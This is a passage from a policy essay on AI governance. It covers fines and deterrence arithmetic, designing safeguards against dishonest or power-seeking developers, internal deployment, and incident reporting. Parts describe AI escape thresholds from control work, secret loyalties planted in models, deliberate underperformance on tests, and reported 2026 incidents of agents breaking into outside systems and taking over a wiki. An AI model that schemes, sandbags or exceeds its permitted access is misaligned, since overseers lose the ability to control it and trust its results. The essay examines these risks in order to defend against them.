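| EU, for OpenAI | $390 million | $78 million | 156% |

Only the European fine is large enough, and only if the regulator imposes at least 64% of the maximum. Better detection wouldn't make the state fines large enough. If California caught every offender and fined each one $1 million, a company that skipped the safeguard would still save $49 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, California's fine deters a purely selfish company only from skipping safeguards that cost less than $200,000, about what OpenAI spends on ten hours of reviewing its agents. Prosecutors might count one failure as many violations, but they would need more than 250 violations to reach the required sum.

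The $50 million may understate what a company gains by skipping a safeguard, because skipping it can also bring a launch forward. If a product that earns $1 billion a month in profit launches a month earlier, the company gains $1.05 billion and the fine has to exceed $5.25 billion. The FTC fined Facebook nearly that much, $5 billion, over privacy in 2019, but it could do so because Facebook had broken an order from 2012. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so companies might fear an FTC order more than the inquiry that leads to it.

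The power to stop a release would deter companies more than most fines would. In the same example, a two-month delay would cost the company $2 billion, and the regulator wouldn't have to work out how much the company had saved. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the Act. None of the three state laws gives officials a similar power.

A company that gets caught may lose customers, staff and investors as well as paying a fine. If R is the value of those losses, skipping the safeguard loses money on average when p(F + R) > S. With California's $1 million fine, R has to exceed $249 million. That is a small amount for OpenAI, equal to the profit on about 4% of its 2025 sales if half of each dollar of lost sales would have been profit. Investors could impose a loss that large even more easily. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money in September at a value of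 about $1.4 trillion, and a 0.02% fall in that value would be enough.

In practice R is hard to rely on. OpenAI was seeking that money two months after the Hugging Face attack, and the polls hardly moved over the summer. Investors care about harm to strangers mainly when it threatens profits. Customers and investors also can't react to what they never hear about, so a company doesn't lose their goodwill by reporting confidentially to a regulator. R is probably large for a failure that harms paying customers, such as a leak of their data, and small for a skipped test whose consequences may never appear.

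Losses of reputation can even make honesty more expensive. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $100 million in lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out, and it then pays the same $100 million plus a fine for hiding it. Silence is cheaper unless

0.2 × ($100 million + F) > $100 million,

which requires a fine of more than $400 million for concealment. With a $1 million fine, silence costs about $20 million on average, a fifth of the cost of owning up.

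This is a reason to make the penalty for hiding an incident much heavier than the penalty for having one. It also gives a way to measure the value of whistleblower protection. If protection made more staff feel safe to speak, and the chance of exposure rose from 20% to 60%, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile would drop from $400 million to about $67 million.

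## Planning safety without assuming good faith

The arithmetic on fines assumed a company that cares only about money. Most companies aren't that bad, but there has long been a reason to design institutions as if they were. David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), called it a just political maxim "that every man must be supposed a knave." He meant that whoever designs a government should assume officials want only private gain, and set up the government so that they serve the public anyway. Otherwise citizens are protected only by their rulers' goodwill, which the writers Hume was following counted as no security at all.

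Hume added that the maxim is "false in fact", since most people aren't knaves, but he thought it right for politics for two reasons. People care about their honour when they act alone, but members of a group can count on its approval for anything that helps the group, and they soon learn to ignore complaints from outside. An engineer who cuts a test short to meet a launch date may be in this position. Groups also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the whole group acts as if nobody in it cared about the public.

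Hume's point about majorities is weaker than his point about honour, because it assumes that self-interest always sways the majority. If each of seven directors independently has a 60% chance of putting the company ahead of the public, a majority will do so 71% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, a majority will do so only 29% of the time. Voting therefore amplifies the directors' existing tendency, whether good or bad.

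The maxim is a rule for design, so people can follow it without thinking badly of anyone. Suppose one safety plan relies on a company's good faith and works 95% of the time if the company is honest, but 20% of the time if it isn't. Another plan relies on outsiders, and works 90% of the time with an honest company and 70% with a dishonest one. If q is the probability that the company is dishonest, the second plan is better when

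0.90(1 − q) + 0.70q > 0.95(1 − q) + 0.20q,

which simplifies to q > 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Someone who is 90% sure that a company is honest should still prefer the second plan, though only just. Rules also have to cover every developer. If each of five has a 90% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one isn't is 41%.

Alexander Hamilton borrowed Hume's maxim, as the National Constitution Center's edition of Hume's essay points out, and his ally James Madison worked out what it requires. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that each branch of government needs both the legal power to resist the others and a personal motive to use it: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also wrote that members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and shouldn't depend on them for their pay. Gujarat's pollution auditors depended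 on the companies they audited for their pay until the researchers set up a central pool.

Madison made an exception for judges, accepting that other branches might choose them because judges' qualifications matter most. He reasoned that people who hold a post permanently soon stop feeling dependent on whoever gave it to them. Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI, so the same compromise may suit auditors. They would be chosen for their expertise, even if the developers had some say, and would then be very hard to dismiss.

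### Four kinds of developer

Knaves differ, and a measure that stops one kind may do nothing about another. Planners need to consider at least four kinds of developer:

- A careful and able developer looks for dangers, knows how to find them, reports them truthfully and will delay a product because of them.
- A well-meaning but rushed developer is honest and cares about other people, but it cuts corners because competitors are close behind. Its competence suffers first.
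- A dishonest developer hides bad news to protect its sales or share price. It wants to stay in business, so it fears getting caught. Tokyo Electric and the cigarette makers were like this.
- A developer that seeks power for itself has leaders who want control over other people, perhaps over a whole country. It may be very competent, and truthful about everything except its aim. Fines hardly matter to it if success would put its leaders beyond the reach of the courts.

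Outsiders often can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with, and a company can change from one kind to another when it gets a new chief executive or runs short of money. The table rates nine safety measures against each kind. The ratings are judgement calls, and those for computing power, liability and licensing are based on the least experience.

| Measure | Careful and able | Well-meaning but rushed | Dishonest | Seeking power |
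|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Works | Partly, since deadlines lead to looser versions | Barely, since the company writes it and grades itself | No |
| Internal safety team | Works | Works if it can delay a launch | Barely, since leaders can bury what it finds | No, since leaders can bypass or replace it |
| Invited audit | Works | Works, and catches what staff missed | Barely, since the company sets the terms | No |
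| Assigned audit | Works | Works | Works if the auditor can demand records | Partly, if it reaches projects that few staff know about |
| Whistleblowers | Seldom needed | Works | Works if the law protects them | Works while the plan still needs many staff |
| Reports by victims | Works, but late | Works, but late | Works if victims notice | Too late |
| Outside checks on computing power | Adds little | Adds little | Partly, by exposing undeclared training | Partly, by exposing a secret project |
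| Liability | Adds little | Partly, by making a delay cheaper than an accident | Partly, if victims can trace the harm | No, since the winner may control the courts |
| Licensing | Adds little | Works, since rivals must wait too | Works if the licensing body can inspect | Partly, if it can refuse early enough |

Safety frameworks, internal safety teams and invited audits fail with a dishonest developer because all three need its cooperation. Even a good invited audit has this weakness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the internal models of four competing companies, which gave up the right to approve the published report, a right they had held over some of METR's earlier work. But each company could redact non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also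 leave without public notice at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers wouldn't have known if a fifth company had joined and left after seeing where the study was heading.

An assigned audit still works with a dishonest developer, because somebody else chooses the auditor and sets the terms. Whistleblowing works when an employee's interests differ from the company's. Hume used a similar difference to explain why the House of Commons had not taken all power from the king, though it could have. The king had many offices to give away, so most members would have lost personally if the Commons had taken his power. At an AI company, personal interest mostly favors silence, since staff who own shares gain when the company successfully hides bad news. Legal protection reduces what an employee loses by speaking up, and a reward would give the employee a positive reason to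 do so.

When a developer is rushed, the main benefit of licensing is that it binds all developers. If they all must wait for a licence, a company can no longer excuse its haste by saying it can't slow down alone, and its careful staff no longer have to win an argument about competitors.

Computing power is one of the few things an outsider could check without the company's help. A company can rewrite its own test reports, but a large training run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and the suppliers of both keep their own records. Outsiders could use those records to detect a project, though not to learn its purpose, and the records will reveal less as training becomes more efficient.

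No measure in the table is rated as working with all four kinds, so a plan has to combine several. Assigned audits, protected whistleblowers and records of computing power kept by outsiders would be a sensible start, because the company would have to corrupt three unrelated groups to defeat all three. One drawback of distrustful rules is that they can make honest people behave worse.

### How much care to plan for

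Some safety researchers already sort their plans by how careful they expect a developer to be. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, describes four situations and is mainly concerned with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

In the best situation, a developer can make a serious argument that its systems are safe. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean that the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get past the safety measures. He thought competition would probably keep developers from meeting this standard. In the second situation, a reasonable developer is in a great hurry. In the third, the developer is also unreasonable, not competent at safety, and unwilling to put much effort into it. In the fourth, a developer or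 its country is fighting for survival and considers losing to its own AI no worse than losing to the enemy, so it should accept much bigger risks.

Shlegeris thought that planners spent too much time on favorable situations, so he worked through a bad one. In it, an AI company occasionally talks about risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its staff do. They have little influence, so they can only do things that the company would find easier to tolerate than to fire them over. Their safety measures can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and can't make anybody else's work harder, or the company will drop them. He thought that ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the risk.

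If a careless company is well ahead of the rest, Shlegeris suggests that careful companies should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader could easily adopt, even if work on their own systems suffers somewhat. If several companies are level and only some are careless, worried staff at a careless one should guard against that company's mistakes and leave general research to people elsewhere.

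Readers of the post first objected to its assumption that ten people would get 3% of the company's computing power. One pointed out that ten people in a research staff of about 1,000 would expect 1%, and would probably get about 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other researchers' work. Even Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety, reported that only about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week. That figure is a share of research computing only, but 3% of all computing power still looks optimistic for ten people the company barely tolerates.

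The same reader, who had worked at Google, thought that almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work, though monitoring a company's own use of its models after the fact might disrupt it very little. Others pointed out that leaders could deliberately create obstacles by keeping teams from sharing information, no longer hiring people who worry about misalignment, or using AI to run the most important project with a handful of trusted staff. Shlegeris's scenario is about a careless company, and these objections apply more to a dishonest or power-seeking one. Ten insiders help more when leaders don't care what they do than when leaders want to keep them from knowing what is happening.

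Shlegeris usually advises worried staff not to leave a company that has very few safety people, but he doesn't give that advice to staff at Anthropic, which has many. A public resignation like Jacob Coxon's gives outsiders some evidence, but it leaves one fewer concerned person inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, published a sequel in October 2025 that divides plans for misalignment into A, B, C and D.

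A safety plan can also depend on too many things going right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Google's safety plan of April 2025 the best from any frontier company, but lists eight conditions it depends on. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. A plan that needs only one of two independent safeguards to succeed, each with a 70% chance, works 91% of the time. Assuming good faith adds the same condition to every safeguard the company runs itself, so if that condition fails, those safeguards may all fail together.

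### Using AI to seize power

The argument for planning against the fourth kind of developer doesn't depend on anyone being a film villain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

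Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to turn up. Any of them can refuse, and expecting others to refuse makes each person less willing to join. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this protects against a plot. If a plot needs 50 people and each independently has a 90% chance of going along and keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 0.5%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is 73%.

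AI could remove the need for other people in three ways, according to the report:

- Organisations could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey one leader. This could happen openly and for ordinary reasons, for example because a head of state insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief.
- Someone could train AI systems to serve them secretly. A chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI systems could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after, until such systems were running in the army.
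- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves, and use it to hack, to design weapons or to plan political strategy far better than anyone else.

These ways of misusing AI reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could hide a model's secret loyalty from auditors with worse tools. The executive could also instruct a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

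In 2023, a staff revolt brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. Staff could use the same power against a chief executive who was planning something dreadful. But a company that replaced most of its researchers with AI would no longer have to worry about a walkout, and fewer people would be there to notice a plot and report it.

The report proposes three groups of safeguards. The first is a set of rules. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties in AI, and nobody should personally control enough military AI to stage a coup. The second is enforcement, including independent audits that look for hidden loyalties and have access to the training data and code. Security should also hold against the company's most senior executives, which is unusual because they normally decide who gets access to what. The third is to spread information and access. Staff, auditors,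 officials and legislators from all major parties should know what the best systems can do, and governments should buy military AI from several suppliers.

Forethought accepts that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup could remove some safeguards first. Others are harder to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Forethought also seems right to argue that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so a safeguard that a determined plotter could beat would still stop the opportunists.

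Spreading access also creates danger, because more people could use AI to help design weapons. Forethought proposes sharing most abilities widely but giving the most dangerous ones only to several trusted bodies, which would monitor each other's use of them. But each additional body is another place from which someone could steal these abilities. Strict rules would also make AI less useful, and nobody knows how a system should behave in a constitutional crisis when two authorities both claim to be acting legally.

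The argument's logic is stronger than its evidence. It rests on scenarios, and its authors said in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI much more advanced than existed then. Some of it has since become less hypothetical, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together in large numbers without anyone ordering them to. That is still far from controlling an army, and nobody has publicly shown that any AI leader has planned anything of the kind.

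A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a successful coup would be some evidence that AI systems do what their owners want, but thought that attempting one would make it much easier for disobedient AI to take power for itself. The plotter, in the reader's view, would have to trust the AI to do the work and would have few people to keep it under control. If the reader is right, even a leader who cares only about personal power has a reason to support the safeguards.

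### Models that never leave the company

Any of these plans would begin with models that the public can't use. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that none of this happens when a company uses a model only internally, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

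Risks can also be greater inside the companies. They often give their own researchers versions of a model trained to comply with any request, and they let internal systems read private code, change it and start new training runs. Dario Amodei has said that AI generates about 90% of Anthropic's code. Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it has met the first. Companies' internal models therefore help determine what they release next.

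Kwon and Casper studied how European and American rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026, and found three kinds of gap. The first is in what the rules cover. The California and New York laws make developers review their safety assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would punish developers for deploying a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only when the developer releases it outside the company. Under that bill, a company could use a very capable system internally for years with no penalty.

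The second gap is that an internal model can change a lot between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March it may be able to do far more, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to report their combined effect until the next quarterly summary. A regulator can review a customer-facing product when a new version comes out, but an internal model that changes daily has no such natural points for review.

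The third gap is that regulators can often demand detailed records, but they can't see enough to know what to ask for or whom to ask. New York's law helps a little by making large developers register, but it doesn't make them list their internal systems. California and New York both require confidential quarterly summaries, but not the test data behind them, and neither state has a way to check that the summaries are accurate. In the EU, a developer has to produce its most detailed report when it puts a model on the market, so for a purely internal model officials mostly see a general description of its safety procedures. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier survey of the subject, acknowledged throughout that little information exists about how companies use models internally, and counted that lack as a governance problem in its own right.

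What should companies disclose? Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of questions about what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safety measures it applies and who is in charge of them. If a company answers only four, they would choose these:

1. Which worrying kinds of behaviour do you watch for, and what will you do if you see them?
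2. How do your internal models' abilities differ from those of your public ones?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to your training process does a human expert review, and how?

The paper proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. The public would get a general version, and regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the sensitive details. This meets most of the companies' reasonable objections, such as the worry that a competitor would learn their research plans or a thief would learn their defences. The paper also raises a harder objection, that a company that must publish what it finds may look less closely at itself.

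Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That is too hopeful about a dishonest developer. The record embarrasses a company only if somebody discovers the truth, which is least likely when a model is deployed internally. When the state fine is $1 million, such a company may readily file a false report about a valuable model. The proposal is good as it stands for careful or rushed developers, since having to answer the fourth question might lead a rushed company to notice that nobody is reviewing the changes.

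An auditor could verify some of a company's answers without much access. Suppose a company says that a human expert reviews every change to its training process, but experts review only 60% of them. The auditor picks ten changes at random and asks for the review records. The chance that all ten have one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the auditor would almost certainly catch the lie. The auditor has to choose the sample, and the company mustn't be able to forge the records quickly, but neither condition requires the company to hand over the model. Answers about how a company would respond to worrying behaviour are much harder to check, because there is nothing to sample until that behaviour occurs.

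### When the government is no more trusted than the company

Assigned audits, licences and fines all need an authority to impose them. Many Americans wouldn't trust that authority either. In Pew's 2026 survey, more Americans doubted the government than doubted the companies. Forethought lists heads of state among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI, so moving control from a chief executive to a president could replace one risk of misuse with another.

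Madison argued that a government must first be able to control the people it governs, and must then be made to control itself. He thought elections were the main protection but not enough, so he also wanted to divide power. The United States divides it between the federal government and the states, and then among the branches of each, which he called a "double security". This doesn't require any body to be trustworthy, as long as its members would lose something by letting another body take over.

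Forethought applies the same reasoning to proposals for a single national AI project. Centralising could reduce some risks, since one project wouldn't be racing domestic rivals and could have better security. But nobody outside the project would have comparable systems to check its work, and the army and the government would depend on one supplier. Forethought recommends against centralising unless other risks make it necessary. In that case, it wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and limits on what any one official can decide alone.

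Power in AI is now more divided than people who distrust everybody may think. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who don't answer to the president, extracted conditions from OpenAI. The European Commission can fine American developers and doesn't depend on them or Washington for its budget. Companies can check governments too, as Anthropic did when it refused to lift its safeguards for the Trump administration. Such a refusal protects the public only as long as no other developer will supply the same thing without conditions, so it is another reason to avoid having a single supplier, but little reason to rely on any supplier's conscience.

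A federal law that overrode the state laws would remove one of Madison's two layers, which is a reason to be wary of such bills whoever writes them. The developers' complaint that they shouldn't have to follow dozens of different rules is fair. Congress could address it by setting one national standard and letting state attorneys general enforce it. Then a federal agency that lost interest or had friends in the industry couldn't end enforcement by itself.

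Dividing power also raises the question of how many bodies it should take to stop a release. Madison worried that an official with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and abuse it in extraordinary ones. Suppose three independent bodies can each recognise 60% of dangerous releases and would each block 5% of safe ones, by mistake or to hurt a political opponent.

| Who can block a release | Dangerous releases blocked | Safe releases blocked |
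|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 94% | 14% |
| Any two together | 65% | 0.7% |

Letting any one body block a release stops nearly all the dangerous ones, but it also lets a hostile official block any company's releases. Requiring two bodies to agree nearly eliminates that abuse but lets a third of the dangerous releases through. A mixed rule would let any one body pause a release for a few weeks and require a second to extend the pause. That would limit the harm an abusive veto does to the company and give the other bodies time to examine what the first one found.

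All of this depends on each body getting its information separately. California's law allows its attorney general and its emergency services office to pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but doesn't require them to. If those two offices have been captured, nobody else learns what the reports say. Sending each report to at least two bodies that answer to different people would add almost no burden for the developer. A company that lies would then have to tell both the same lie, and an official who wanted to bury a report would need to know that nobody else had read it.

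## Choosing how hard to press: what distrust costs

Rules that treat everyone as a knave, as Hume recommended, also apply to honest companies. Tough rules can make honest people less willing to do more than required, overload them with paperwork, or teach them to keep quiet about mistakes, which may leave the public less safe. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from settings far from AI, such as day-care centres, schools and cockpits.

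### Fines that work like prices

When parents collect a child late from day care, a teacher has to stay behind. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested whether a fine would make parents more punctual at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later, those centres dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never charged one.

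| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and couldn't rule out either. Perhaps parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy once there was a fine. Or perhaps they had worried that the centre might do something drastic, such as expel their child, and learned from the fine that $2.70 was the worst they faced. If the second explanation is right, an AI developer could likewise learn from a law's small maximum fine that it has little to fear.

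The result may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in online surveys, and in their initial results a fine reduced the lateness people expected. The surveys don't refute the original study, because they measured what people think they would do, while Gneezy and Rustichini counted what parents did. Gneezy and Rustichini also accepted that a large enough fine would have stopped the lateness.

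*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (Bowles, 2008) reviewed 41 experiments and found that incentives usually weakened people's ethical motives, an effect known as crowding out. In one experiment, rural Colombians who depended on forests chose how much to take from a shared resource. With no rules, they took an amount about halfway between the selfish choice and what was best for the group. Some groups were then allowed to talk among themselves, and their members took less, even though they couldn't make binding promises. Other groups were given an official limit, with a fine too small to make obeying it profitable. They obeyed at first, but by the last three rounds they acted almost entirely selfishly.

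Bowles also found that penalties did much less of this damage when the person threatening them was asking for a fair share. When members of a group punished each other without standing to gain, low contributors gave more, apparently out of shame. Shame may also be part of why reading INPO's grades aloud to a room of chief executives worked. A modest Irish tax on plastic bags cut their use by 94%, and carrying one became embarrassing. But Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and judged that incentives strengthen goodwill less often than they weaken it.

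These experiments tested individuals, but individuals make a company's decisions. Suppose companies face 100 decisions about whether to skip a costly safeguard. In 60, the people deciding keep it out of conscience, and in the other 40 they consider only the money and skip it. Now suppose a fine leads people to consider only the money in ten of the conscientious decisions too. If the fine prevents skipping in only 10% of the 50 financial decisions, companies skip 45 safeguards, five more than with no fine. If it prevents skipping in 75%, they skip 12 or 13, even though the same ten decisions are no longer made out of conscience.

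In this example, a fine does more good than harm only if it deters over 20% of financial decisions. The American states' fines of about $1 million would deter almost nobody from skipping a $50 million safeguard, so crowding out is most worrying with these fines. Raising them would help more than abolishing them. Bowles similarly noted that when crowding out weakens an incentive without reversing its effect, the right response may be a bigger incentive.

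### Checks that reward paperwork

O'Neill's 2002 lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, were partly an attack on how Britain had begun to check its public services. Officials chose indicators that were easy to measure, which gave schools a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest exams and hospitals a reason to favour the treatments that shortened waiting lists fastest. "Perverse incentives are real incentives," she said. Professionals also spent time compiling evidence to protect themselves against complaints, which left less time for patients and pupils.

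O'Neill borrowed the phrase "audit explosion" from the accounting scholar Michael Power, whose book *The Audit Society* (1997) described how auditing had spread since the early 1980s from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's own control systems instead of its work, so an organisation can pass by keeping good records of a bad process. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discussed critics' complaints that the book relied too heavily on Britain and on cases where auditing had already taken hold. The second complaint is serious, because studying only those cases can't show how often auditing takes hold.

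AI safety is vulnerable to this problem because nobody has a good measure of it. An auditor who counts completed tests gives a developer a reason to run many easy ones. O'Neill also warned that people who know everything they write will become public may massage the truth. Deep audits that include staff messages could lead staff to raise their frankest worries by phone instead, even if the auditor never publishes the messages. Audits also take up the time of scarce safety staff. An audit that takes 30% of a 40-person safety team's time uses the equivalent of 12 researchers, and it needs to be worth more than the work they would otherwise have done.

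The best evidence that outside checks can work comes from Gujarat, where factories cut their pollution once they no longer chose their own auditors. But those auditors were measuring smoke, and Responsible Care's certifiers, who checked management practices, made no discernible difference. O'Neill wanted better accountability rather than less of it. She proposed that professionals explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge them. For an AI developer, that would mean having a few experts stay for months, follow up whatever looks odd and write down their judgement without a checklist.

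### Protecting people who report mistakes

Aviation regulators learned decades ago that pilots won't report their errors to someone who will punish them. Since 1975, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. NASA stamps the strip that has the reporter's name on it, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the FAA won't ask for these reports or use them for enforcement, and says nobody has breached their confidentiality under NASA's management.

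The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way. It can then record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA hasn't found that the person committed another violation in the past five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days.

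NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to crash investigators, with the names attached in both cases. It also bars the scheme's analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, gives an example of what the scheme catches. Accascina had been told to stay out of some restricted airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought he had clearance and flew through a corner of the airspace. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could kill people on a busier day.

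In August 2026 an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations proposed something similar for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to learn from security incidents confidentially. Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would have set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. Accascina's main criticism is that it has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organisations would run it and governments could only observe. He wants a simple default in which reports stay confidential and the lessons become public.

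Letting companies report incidents in confidence could greatly reduce the fine needed to make honesty pay. In the earlier example, a company would lose $100 million in business by reporting an incident publicly and had a 20% chance of exposure if it hid it, so the fine for hiding it had to exceed $400 million. A confidential report might leak, or the incident might come out some other way. If the chance of exposure is 22%, reporting in confidence costs $22 million on average, while hiding the incident costs 0.2 × ($100 million + F), where F is the fine. Reporting is therefore cheaper once F exceeds $10 million.

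A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would give AI companies immunity after that summer's escapes. He also noted that controllers can see an aircraft on radar without a report, whereas the public learned about the escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. Pilots have a reason to report in exchange for protection because somebody may already have seen them. AI companies have much less reason to do so unless whistleblowers, victims or auditors are likely to expose them.

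A scheme for AI would also need firm exclusions, or companies would use it to bury scandals:

| What aviation excludes | AI equivalent | How the 2026 cases fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Any incident that reached systems or people outside the company | Excludes the Hugging Face, Australian and Anthropic break-ins |
| Crimes | Falsifying records, or destroying evidence | No publicly known case |
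| Deliberate violations | Choosing to skip a required test or hide an incident | Disputed for the German wiki |
| Lack of competence | Being unable to contain a model after repeated attempts | Arguable for OpenAI by September |
| Late reports | Missing a short deadline after discovery | Excludes the Australian breaches |

An early FAA report form also excluded recklessness and gross negligence, and an AI scheme should do the same. Whoever ran the scheme would then have to decide, for example, whether OpenAI was negligent to resume its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

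The remaining cases would mostly be near misses, which are worth knowing about. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in late May. If a neutral body had quietly passed that on, Anthropic might have searched its own records weeks earlier.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish people for them, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. A voluntary programme for AI could start with individual engineers, as aviation's did with pilots, because forgiving an engineer's honest mistake is easier to justify than forgiving a company's.

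### The less careful rival

People who defend the more open AI companies often argue that pressing them hard helps their rivals, because a company that publishes its failures draws headlines and subpoenas and loses customers, while one that never looks for failures avoids all of this. The first FTC subpoenas to become public went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had published detailed accounts of their own incidents.

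Pressing only the more careful company can make everyone less safe. Suppose two companies each have half the market. The careful one would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year if it served the whole market, and the careless one a 10% chance. If risk is proportional to market share, the total is 6%. Critics then press only the careful company, which cuts its full-market risk from 2% to 1% but loses ten points of market share to its rival. The total rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.4%.

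This argument fails if customers don't move. In this example, pressure reduces the total risk as long as the careful company loses fewer than about 5.6 points of market share. A large shift looks unlikely, since the polls hardly moved after the summer's incidents. Pressure on one company can also affect others, as when Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's scandal. If pressing the careful company also cut the careless one's risk from 10% to 9%, the total would be 5.8% even after the ten-point shift.

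The argument also depends on outsiders knowing which company is the careful one. Any company can claim to be careful and ask for leniency, and a company that publishes more may just have better writers. A safer response is to ask every developer the same questions and score a missing answer as a bad one, so that no company does better by staying silent than by admitting a problem.

Rules that bind everyone avoid the problem, and may encourage those who are careful. Bowles describes an experiment in which Japanese students contributed more to a common fund when they knew that others would be punished for not cooperating, even though their own incentives were the same. They seem to have been willing to cooperate as long as others couldn't take advantage of them.

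### Starting gently and escalating

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine trust and toughness in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator that always punishes loses the goodwill of companies that would have cooperated, and one that always persuades lets the rest exploit it. So the regulator should begin with persuasion, get tougher if the company doesn't respond, and ease off when it does. They drew the steps as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, because most cases should end there, and loss of the company's licence at the tip. Companies respond to persuasion partly because they know the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

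One of the experiments Bowles reviewed supports the idea. Investors sent money to a trustee, who could send some back. Some investors could threaten a fine if they got back too little. Trustees returned the least when investors threatened the fine, and the most when investors could have threatened it but chose not to. Only a third of the investors who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50% more than those who did.

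Here is how a regulator with all of Ayres and Braithwaite's steps might have handled the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over:

| Step | What the regulator does | When it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Asks OpenAI privately, after the Hugging Face attack, whether its agents have done anything similar | No full answer in two weeks |
| Warning letter | Puts the questions in writing, with a deadline | OpenAI refuses, or the answer proves false |
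| Civil penalty | Orders OpenAI to hand over the records, and fines it for each day of delay | The records show that leaders hid the matter |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutes anyone who lied to investigators | More hidden incidents under the same leaders |
| Suspension | Bars OpenAI from running agents with web access for a fixed period | OpenAI doesn't fix the cause |
| Revocation | Ends its permission to run such agents | |

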